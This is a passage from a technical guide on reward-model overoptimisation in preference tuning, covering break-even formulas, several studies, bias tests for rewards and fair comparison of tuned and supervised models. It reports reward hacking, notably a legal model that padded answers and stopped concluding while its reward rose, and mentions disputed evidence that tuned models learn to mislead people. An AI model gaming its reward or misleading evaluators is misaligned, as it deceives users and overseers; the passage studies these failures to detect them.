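For best-of-n, the slope of $R$ is $a-2bd$, so $R$ peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. It returns to zero at $d=a/b$, twice as far. Since KL divergence is the square of $d$, the break-even point is at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

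For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so the score peaks when $\log d=a/b-1$. It returns to zero when $\log d=a/b$. Between those two points, the distance grows by a factor of $e$, and the KL divergence by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A run that peaks at 10 nats would return to its starting score at about 74 nats.

Neither ratio depends on $a$ or $b$, so the formulas also give the share of the peak gain that is left at any multiple of the peak's KL divergence:

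| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain left, reinforcement learning | Gain left, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

If the reinforcement-learning formula holds, stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence still keeps 85% of the peak gain, while running to four times the peak's KL divergence keeps 61%. A team that doesn't know where the peak is would therefore do better to stop too early than too late.

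These ratios are uncertain because the break-even point may lie well beyond the data behind the formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted results well for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. If a run peaks after more than about 32 samples, 4 times the peak's KL divergence is more than 10 nats, and nobody has checked the formula there. A run that peaked at 54 samples would need about 440,000 to break even. For best-of-n with a reward model of this kind, the computation required would usually stop a developer long before that.

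The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support than the best-of-n formula, which Gao and colleagues fixed before collecting the high-KL data. They make no such claim for the reinforcement-learning formula, and they say it probably fails close to the supervised model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They had also tried $d\,(a-b\,d^{\gamma})$, and the best fits had a small $\gamma$. For that family, the break-even point comes at $(1+\gamma)^{2/\gamma}$ times the KL divergence of the peak, so a modest change in the curve's assumed shape moves it noticeably. The multiple is 7.4 as $\gamma$ approaches zero, 6.2 at $\gamma=0.2$, and 4 at $\gamma=1$, where the curve is the same as the best-of-n formula.

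The rule can fail completely with a different reward. In Gans's three-answer example, quality under the ideal formula peaks at 0.60 nats and returns to its starting level by 1.10, less than twice as far. The 7.4 rule would have put the break-even point at 4.4 nats, further than that model can move. The best-of-n rule is somewhat closer, predicting about 34 samples when the true figure is 19. In both cases, a team relying on the rule would have overestimated how far it could optimize before quality fell below its starting level. The ratios suit rewards whose errors grow gradually, as those of Gao's proxies did on average, but they can mislead when a single type of bad answer receives the highest reward.

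Gao and colleagues also use the formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model between rounds. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each round and the distances $d$ add up, $k$ rounds multiply the break-even distance by $k$, and so the corresponding KL divergence by $k^2$. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

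### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, avoids overoptimisation. They tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint for each. GPT-4 judged the tuned models' summaries against those in the dataset.

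With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the constraint was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best within the first quarter of a pass through the data. A team that trains for a full pass and tests only the final model could therefore train well past the best version without knowing it.

The DPO, SLiC and IPO losses all depend on how much more the tuned model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. DPO's loss keeps falling as this margin grows, so training always pushes to widen it. SLiC's loss stops changing once the margin reaches a set value, and IPO's rises again beyond it. As this would suggest, IPO moved less far from the reference model and overoptimised less, with little or no overoptimisation in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. SLiC, however, behaved much like DPO, so a loss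 that stops rewarding a wider margin is evidently not enough by itself to prevent overoptimisation.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, drifted furthest from its starting point, scored lowest and began to decline almost immediately. In smaller models, the length of an answer also explained more of how far tuning had raised its probability. Adding a correction for length to the training objective changed where scores peaked but did not prevent the later decline. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that length is only one feature these methods can exploit.

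Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fits these win rates surprisingly well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which Gao found for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The reinforcement-learning formula would put the break-even point at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, while the quadratic in $d$ would put it at 4 times. We can't tell from these data which is right.

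As in the 2020 study, the judge compared the tuned summaries with those in the dataset, not with the starting model's. The experiment gives good evidence that DPO can go past its peak, but it was not set up to test whether any of these runs ended below its own starting model.

### How much more labels help

If a reward model's errors come from too few labels, collecting more should raise the peak. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) quantifies this effect. Gao and colleagues had earlier varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect.

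The argument in Aouad and colleagues treats tuning as choosing the best item from a large pool. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Someone labels $M$ pairs. Those pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels carry no information about the rest. The best of $N$ independent normal draws lies, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so the number of labelled answers limits the possible gain. The KL divergence $K$ limits it separately, to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

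$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit. Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons raises the limit slowly. If every answer were relevant ($p=1$), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by only 37%, from about 3.8 to about 5.2 standard deviations.

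The formula also suggests a limit on useful tuning. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, more drift cannot raise the ceiling. For 300,000 comparisons, that limit is about 13 nats at most, and lower when $p$ is small. In practice nobody knows $p$, which stands for how well labels on one prompt carry over to others, so the formula is a guide to how the limit grows but can't set it for a particular run. Beyond the limit the ceiling stays flat, but it describes only the most a model can gain, and a reward with systematic errors can still leave the model well below it.

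To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They used a released model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to generate the answers. For each proxy, they measured the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this maximum, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself.

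But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy its difference from the square root was far from statistically significant. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root. Returns to labelling diminish sharply whichever form is correct. The experiment added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so it cannot separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

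Aouad and colleagues did not tune a language model in this work. They used best-of-n and also reweighted existing samples according to the ideal formula, with similar results. They report only the best result for each proxy, so their curves show how high the peak can be but not how far results might fall in a careless run.

### A legal model that stopped answering

The clearest recent example of tuning that left a model worse than its starting point used a deliberately bad reward. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used GRPO to tune Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. It standardised each count against the starting model's typical output, capped it at three standard deviations and weighted the three counts at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

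The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests, and covered subjects such as hearsay, jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Training used 476 questions and ran for 476 steps. Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on the same 320 new questions before and after tuning, counting a missing answer as wrong.

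| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The tuned model got 141 questions wrong that the starting model had got right, and 4 right that the starting model had got wrong. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and on 9 of them it fell to zero. It fell even though the training reward rose from about −0.5 to about +1.7, and it was measured with an answer key that played no part in the reward.

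Nearly all of the loss came from missing answers. Accuracy on answered questions was higher, at 65.7%, but that figure is based on about 35 responses and has an uncertainty range of 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, with only five questions answered. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model's legal reasoning got better or worse.

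The answers probably disappeared because many responses reached the length limit before giving them. Responses could be no longer than 256 tokens, and the answer had to come last. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. In the training logs, average length rose from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training, and the final value was exactly 256.

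Another possible explanation, from Sahoo and Shenk, is that the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. They prove that never answering is an optimal strategy when the reward counts only surface features and answering doesn't affect those features. In their scoring, a bare "Answer: Yes" gets about −1.1, while the average response late in training got about 1.0. That explains why short answers disappeared, but it doesn't show that the model would withhold an answer if it had enough tokens to give one. Rerunning the tuned model with a higher token limit would distinguish the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that to future work.

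How missing answers are scored also affects which model looks better. During training, Sahoo and Shenk logged a second score that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and it stayed near zero throughout. On the 320 test questions, this score would fall only from about 0.10 for the original model to 0.03 for the tuned one, because the original was little better than guessing and its wrong answers nearly cancelled its right ones. If a wrong answer did more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer did good, the tuned model would score higher. A lawyer might well accept that weighting, but is unlikely to want 193 words of legal prose with no conclusion.

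The decline started early. Sahoo and Shenk tested three checkpoints from the first tenth of training on the smaller set of 84 questions:

| Training step | Logged KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | 33.3% |

There is no initial rise here like the one Gao and colleagues saw. This agrees with the covariance condition, because even before tuning, the longer and more lawyerly-looking responses were slightly less likely to be correct.

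The KL values look too small to account for the fall. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. That is 6 percentage points at 0.00725 nats and about 2 at 0.00093, so the two checkpoints should differ by no more than about 8 points, but the measured difference was nearly 17. Chance could explain the rest, which amounts to about 7 questions out of 84. Alternatively, the log may have recorded the average divergence per token, as training software often does. With 136 tokens in a response, 0.00725 per token comes to about 1 nat for the whole response. This experiment is therefore not proof that a model can lose 17 points of accuracy within a hundredth of a nat of KL divergence.

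The result may not apply to a team's own model. The starting point was a released chat model that had already been through its developer's own training, not a freshly made supervised model. No serious developer would choose this reward for legal work, and the experiment used one set of weights and one random seed. It does show how a tuned model can fail in a way that has little to do with what it knows. A fluent response in good legal style could easily pass a quick reading, and so could its citations. All 12 case names extracted from the tuned model's responses on the smaller set looked structurally plausible, although one, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times in unrelated responses.

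### When the reward itself does not rise

A tuned model can also do worse than its starting point because the tuning failed to raise the reward. A team needs to check that the reward rose before attributing the decline to the reward's bias. In the legal experiment, the reward rose by more than two points while accuracy collapsed, so the optimiser was working and the problem was in the reward. If the average reward on fresh prompts is flat or falling, the model has not learned to earn more reward, and fixing the reward's biases may not help.

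With GRPO, a model can learn very slowly even when the checker is completely accurate. GRPO scores each answer relative to its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time, and the checker awards 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. With 8 answers per problem, about 92% of groups will contain no correct solution. With 64 answers, about 53% will. If the model gets worse during such a run, the likelier causes are things like an excessive learning rate or a bug in the code. Easier problems, larger groups or more supervised training first might help, but none of these would fix a biased reward.

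DPO makes the diagnosis harder because there is no separate reward to plot. The main substitutes are the training loss and the share of preference pairs that the model ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues compared both with win rates. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had little or no relationship with the quality of the summaries. For IPO, the relationship was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it vanished among models of the same size. Loss was no more informative. The loss and ranking accuracy of a DPO run can therefore both look good while its outputs get worse, and a disappointing loss doesn't mean that the outputs are bad.

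An experiment can show whether DPO improves or damages a supervised model only if DPO starts from that model and the result is compared with it. A team might instead skip supervised training, apply DPO directly to a raw pre-trained model, and find that the result performs worse than a supervised model. This shows that DPO was a poor replacement for supervised training, but the team could also misread it as evidence that preference tuning does harm.

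## Testing the reward signal for bias

A team can test a reward for bias before tuning starts. It needs samples from the supervised model, a few hundred edited answers and an independent evaluator, which is a person, model or test that was not used to produce the reward and does not share its known biases. Some biases appear only after tuning has changed the model's answers, so the team also has to keep checking during training.

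### Why a good accuracy figure is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed test set where it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Very low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to relabel a popular preference dataset, removed toxic, ambiguous and empty pairs, and tested ten reward models on the rest. Several scored close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and one agreed with the labels on only 25% of pairs in a test of helpfulness. When they used PPO to tune a language model against four of these reward models, the more accurate ones generally gave better results, although they also measured those results with a reward score.

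Among reward models that are all fairly accurate, accuracy is a poor guide to which will work best. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used three open reward models to label answer pairs for DPO. The largest was 96.6% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test set, and the smallest was 89.0% accurate. The chat model Gemma-2-9b-it performed about equally well when trained on either one's labels, winning 59.0% and 58.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length.

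A reward's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, not on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues prove that tuning is slow when a reward gives similar scores to the answers a model is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also prove that tuning with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than tuning with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. These results concern speed, not harm, but they are a reason to check the spread of a reward's scores as well as its accuracy.

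A reward model may also be accurate on a test set of other models' outputs but inaccurate on outputs from the model it will tune. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained reward models and supervised models on questions from StackExchange, and the reward models did well on held-out preference data. They then collected answers to 1,000 instructions from two of the supervised models and asked people which answer in each pair was better. The best reward model's rankings differed from people's on 35% of pairs according to the abstract, or about 40% according to the results section.

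Not all of that mismatch is error in the reward, because people also disagree with each other, as the labellers in the Reddit study did. But tuning gave better results when Lu and colleagues removed the instructions where the reward and people disagreed, so at least some of the mismatch had been making the results worse.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a bias. In tests by Shinoda and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX was right on 95.1% of RewardBench pairs where the better answer was longer and 77.9% where it was shorter. The 70-billion-parameter model showed almost no such gap, but on RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness, its accuracy was 92.8% when the better answer was more stylish and 52.4% when the worse answer was. A test set can miss a strong style bias if it has too few close pairs where the worse answer is more stylish.

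### Correlation within each prompt

The first check estimates the covariance that determines whether early tuning helps. The team might draw eight answers to each of 200 prompts from the supervised model and score all 1,600 with both the reward and the independent evaluator. It then subtracts each prompt's average from both sets of scores and correlates the adjusted scores. Subtracting the averages removes differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't affect tuning.

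With this many answers, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.03. For a group of 20 prompts it is about 0.08, so a weak negative correlation is easy to miss. Noise in the evaluator also pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If two independent evaluations of the same answers correlate at 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42. Evaluating some answers twice shows how large this effect is.

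A clearly negative correlation is reason enough to stop. The legal reward used by Sahoo and Shenk would probably have failed this test. A positive correlation is less conclusive. In Gans's three-answer example, the correlation was high even though the reward overrated a poor answer, which appears in only about 15% of groups of eight.

### Paired edits

Correlation can show that a reward is unreliable without showing why. Researchers can look for the cause with an edit test, which changes one feature of an answer but keeps its content the same.

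Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took model answers that contained a given format feature, such as bold text, and made a second version without it. They built 200 pairs for each feature and ran them through seven preference models, including GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge. These are the percentages of pairs in which four of the seven preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half:

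| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

If a feature makes no difference to quality, the reward model should score the version with that feature higher in about 50% of pairs, give or take about 7 points with 200 pairs. A figure of 15% for emojis is as much a bias as 85%, and tuning would push emojis out of the answers. OffsetBias-RM, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favours lists more strongly than the original does, so a team that corrects one bias should rerun the tests for the rest. The team should also run the tests on the independent evaluator. GPT-4 Turbo, for example,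 would be a poor check on a reward that favours bold text, because it favours bold text too.

When a feature affects quality, as when a list makes instructions easier to follow, people's choices on the same pairs are a better target than 50%. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then tested how often the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred them 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for people. When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, so the length bias was visible only when the better summary was also the shorter one.

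Zhang and colleagues did not test for agreement with the user or for apologies, but similar tests are possible. Agreement is hard to test by editing the answer, because changing whether an answer agrees with the user often changes whether it is right. The team can instead keep a right answer and a wrong answer fixed and edit the prompt. It scores both answers under a neutral prompt, then under one in which the user says they believe the wrong answer. If the right answer leads by 1.2 points under the first prompt and by 0.3 under the second, agreement is worth 0.9 points. Comparing the leads cancels out anything the reward adds equally to every answer to the same prompt.

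To test for a bias towards apologies, the team can add the same apology to the start of answers that don't need one. This makes the answers slightly worse, so a good reward should give the originals higher scores. If the originals score higher only 50% of the time, that would already be a warning.

The size of the score difference also matters for some methods. Under the formula for ideal tuning with β = 0.1, a feature that adds 0.3 points multiplies the odds of an answer by about 20, while one that adds 0.02 points multiplies them by only 1.2. But best-of-n and DPO on reward-labelled pairs use only the order of the scores, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, FsfairX scores a short, correct answer about autumn leaves 0.016 points below a long, heavily formatted one that invents an "autumn hormone". A DPO label would record only that the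 wrong answer scored higher. GRPO can also magnify small differences, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

For DPO on human preference data, the team can train a reward model on the same data, which takes little compute, and run the edits on that model. Looking through the data is unlikely to be enough, because a small number of pairs can create a strong bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing a list from a preference dataset of about 71,600 pairs, then added pairs that favoured lists. Adding roughly 100 pairs (0.14%) raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. In the same test with bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

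Edit tests only cover features that somebody thought to test, and few people would have thought to check whether a reward for summaries favoured the phrase "pls halp".

### A best-of-n rehearsal

Best-of-*n* sampling can expose features that nobody listed, because it selects answers by their reward scores. The team draws perhaps 256 answers to each of 100 prompts from the supervised model, scores them all, and picks the highest-scoring answer among the first 4, 16, 64 and 256. The independent evaluator then compares each of these winners with a randomly chosen answer to the same prompt. This needs no training and only four judgements per prompt. If the winners' advantage shrinks or reverses as *n* grows, reading the worst winners may show which features are raising the score.

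Stiennon and colleagues ran a test of this kind with people as judges. They compared their learned reward models with ROUGE, an older measure that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less than selecting by any of the reward models, and the improvement peaked sooner. A team with several candidate rewards could choose between them in the same way before fine-tuning.

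In Gans's example, the rehearsal would also reveal the problem that the correlation check could miss. With 64 samples, mean quality falls to about 0.54, well below the supervised model's.

The main limitation of best-of-n is that it tests only small amounts of drift from the supervised model. At *n* = 256 the drift is at most about 4.5 nats, whereas the final Reddit model ended about 14 nats from its starting point. Reaching 14 nats with best-of-n would take more than 3 million samples per prompt. A good result therefore applies only to the early part of a long run, and best-of-n cannot reveal behaviour that the supervised model practically never produces. A bad result can also be too pessimistic. In Gans's example, light tuning improves the model even though best-of-64 does badly.

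### Checks during training

A reward model that passes every test before fine-tuning can still become unreliable during it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that the reward model usually stays fixed while the language model moves away from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. In the Reddit study, both the reward model and ROUGE became less reliable. ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from about 57% on the supervised model's summaries to about 50%, no better than guessing, on the tuned model's.

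The team should therefore draw new pairs from the current model at intervals and measure again how often the reward agrees with the independent evaluator. It also needs to measure how often two evaluators agree with each other, because tuned answers can be harder to tell apart. Some pairs should compare an answer from the current model with one from the supervised model, because pairs from the current model alone can miss a fault that all its answers now share. For example, if every answer is padded, neither answer in a pair will lose for its padding.

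Length and format are very easy to track. Zhang and colleagues tuned a supervised Llama 3 model against a reward model deliberately biased towards bold text and lists. PPO and online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to label, increased the use of both more than ordinary DPO did. One round of online DPO on 20,000 pairs had about as much effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000, so teams that use online methods should check length and format more often.

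The 2026 experiment by Shinoda and colleagues shows how much ordinary reward models can change a model's style. For each of about 60,000 prompts, an uncorrected reward model scored five answers, and DPO trained Gemma-2-9b-it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. The averages below are for its answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark:

| Labels from | Length (characters) | Bold markers | Exclamation marks |
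|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 1,323 | 14.8 | 0.42 |
| GRM (2B) | 1,538 | 21.2 | 0.50 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 18.6 | 0.24 |
| INF (70B) | 1,669 | 19.8 | 0.39 |

Answers became 16% to 26% longer and used 26% to 43% more bold markers. The changes with FsfairX match the earlier edit tests, in which that reward model strongly favoured bold text and disfavoured exclamation marks. This suggests that edit tests can predict the direction of a change, although the evidence covers only one reward model and two features.

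Testing the reward signal would not have predicted every result. INF preferred the longer answer in only 50.8% of its labelled pairs, yet training on its labels produced the longest answers. DPO may therefore lengthen answers even when the labels barely favour length, so the team has to measure the model's outputs as well as the reward.

Longer answers are not necessarily worse. Gemma's length-corrected win rate rose from 48.4% to between 55% and 59%. However, the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and correcting for length does not remove its preference for bold text. A rise in length or formatting is a reason to check the answers more closely, but it doesn't show whether they have improved.

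The most direct check is to plot the reward and an independent measure of quality on the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint. The early checkpoints should be close together, since the legal model lost much of its accuracy in the first tenth of training. The measure must also not depend on features that raise the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score from 0 to 1 to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length. Tuning raised the score from 0.84 to 0.98. Nearly every answer was then close to the maximum, so the score could no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones.

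They also propose two statistics for following a run. The *running correlation* is the ordinary correlation between reward and true quality (the +1, −1 or 0 score described earlier) over the most recent 128 training answers. They expect it to be near 1 for a healthy reward and to drift towards 0 or below for a bad one. In the legal experiment it ended at −0.02.

The test requires a correct label for every training answer, and a team with those labels could usually put them into the reward. With eight answers per question, the window covers only 16 questions, so differences between questions get mixed up with differences between answers. Chance alone can move the value by nearly 0.2 in either direction. A value near zero can also mean that quality has stopped varying, for example because nearly every answer is now right.

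The *regret gap* measures how much of the rise in reward has no matching rise in quality:

$$\mathrm{RG}_t=\big[\bar r(t)-\bar r(0)\big]-\alpha\,\big[\bar q(t)-\bar q(0)\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar q$ are smoothed averages of reward and quality, and α is how many points reward typically rose per point of quality gained during the first 10% of training. The gap stays at zero if reward and quality keep moving in that proportion. In the legal experiment, the gap ended at about 1.1.

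This statistic needs the same labels and assumes that reward and quality rise together at the start. In the legal experiment, accuracy was already falling during the period used to set α. If reward rises by 2 points for every point that quality falls, α is −2, and the regret gap stays at zero for as long as that ratio holds. The statistic would then fail to detect a reward that had been harmful from the start. Plotting average reward and average quality separately needs no α and would show reward rising while quality fell.

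## Measuring the two models against each other

In a fair comparison, both models answer the same prompts under the same conditions, and a judge picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. The choice of judge matters as much as the procedure, because a judge that shares the reward's biases can favour the tuned model for the same changes that made it worse.

### Setting up the comparison

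The prompts should match expected use. For an existing product, the team takes a random sample of recent requests. For a new one, it can ask likely users to write some. It then removes any prompt that is the same as, or close to, one it used for training, building the reward or choosing a checkpoint. It also sorts the prompts into groups, such as coding, factual questions and emotional support, before anyone sees the answers. Sorting afterwards makes it too easy to find a grouping that favours one model.

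Both models answer every prompt with the same system prompt, temperature and token limit. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and it can affect the two models differently because tuning tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from all their models at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token, because higher temperatures gave worse summaries. If the two models work best at different temperatures, the team can choose a temperature for each using prompts outside the comparison, then run a second comparison. The team should also count the answers that reach the token limit, since a low limit probably caused most of the missing answers in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment.

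The judge sees one answer from each model, in random order and without the models' names. The order is random because many language-model judges favour one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, but Qwen 3 8B chose answers in one position about 69% of the time. A tuned model always placed in that position would appear to win about 69% of comparisons against an equally good model. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so consistent verdicts do not show that a judge is unbiased.

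Newer judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five language-model judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. A team can also have the judge compare every pair in both orders and combine the verdicts, but this doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping positions lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately misleading pairs.

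The team needs a rule for ties before it sees any results. A common one, which *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses, counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{w+0.5\,d}{N}$$

Here $w$ is the number of wins, $d$ the number of ties and $N$ the number of pairs. With 44 wins, 36 losses and 20 ties, the win rate is 54%, or 55% if the ties are left out. Either rule works if the team keeps to it and reports the number of ties.

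Overall results can hide a large change in a small group of prompts. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used for that personality. A random sample of 400 responses would include only about 10 from this group. The team should therefore sample small but important groups more heavily, report each group separately, and weight each group's results by its share of expected use in the overall win rate.

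### Why the judge must be independent

Suppose the tuned model's answers are always longer and people would prefer them in 45% of pairs, so tuning has made the model slightly worse. A judge agrees with people, except that it picks the longer answer in one in five of the pairs where the shorter one is better. This judge would prefer the tuned model in 56% of pairs. Judging more pairs would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

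The reward model is therefore a poor judge for the final comparison, and so is any language model that scored answers during tuning. Scale Labs, the research arm of a data-labelling company, warned in September 2026 that a judge used in training can keep raising its scores "even as true quality declines". The judge also should not be one of the two models being compared. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle both images and text, found that impartiality was fragile when a judge was also one of the models being evaluated.

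Human judges can share the reward's biases too, especially if they also labelled the preference data. New judges should work from instructions that describe what users need, rather than the guidelines used to build the reward. User approval is not independent of the reward if it was part of it, as it was for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI A/B tested and later withdrew.

Tuned models might learn to mislead people, but the evidence for this is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported the effect on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, criticises the paper's experimental set-ups and reports that the result did not replicate in the one setting tested.

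### What recent tests of judges found

Studies of length bias disagree, partly because they measure different things. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which they take to mean that length bias is now small. But ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so this correlation doesn't show how a judge would treat padding.

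*Judging the Judges* tested this more directly with pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of its judges preferred the longer version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one at −0.12 and GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one, every judge correctly preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs. The paper recommends testing the judge a team plans to use, since the direction of the bias varies between model families.

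Such a test should pad the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a judge that rewards padding errs when the worse answer is padded, while a judge that punishes padding errs when the better answer is padded. A team that pads only the worse answers would therefore miss a bias against padding, which could make a good tuned model look worse than the supervised one.

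Lukassen and colleagues also separate bias from ordinary inconsistency by sending each unchanged prompt twice. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after an edit but 4% when given the same prompt again, the edit accounts for about 8 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the 95% confidence interval for this excess lies entirely above 5 points.

Some judges are typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. In the same study, they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language-model judges, but rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, cut the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%. Tuning often changes a model's tone, so such a judge could seriously misjudge the difference between the two models.

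Before relying on any automated judge, the team should have people judge a few hundred of the same pairs. Raw agreement between the judge and people can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of that drop probably comes from ties, which they left out of the raw figure.

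A judge that does well on a public benchmark may not do well on the team's own prompts. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where verdicts depend on whether an answer is objectively correct.

The comparison also depends on which model the judge's mistakes favour. Suppose the judge wrongly chooses the tuned model's answer in 30% of the pairs where people prefer the supervised model's, but makes the opposite mistake in only 10% of the pairs where people prefer the tuned model's. A reported win rate of 56% for the tuned model would then correspond to a true rate of (0.56 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10), or about 43%. This correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, but a large imbalance between them is reason enough not to use the judge.

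### Length-controlled win rates

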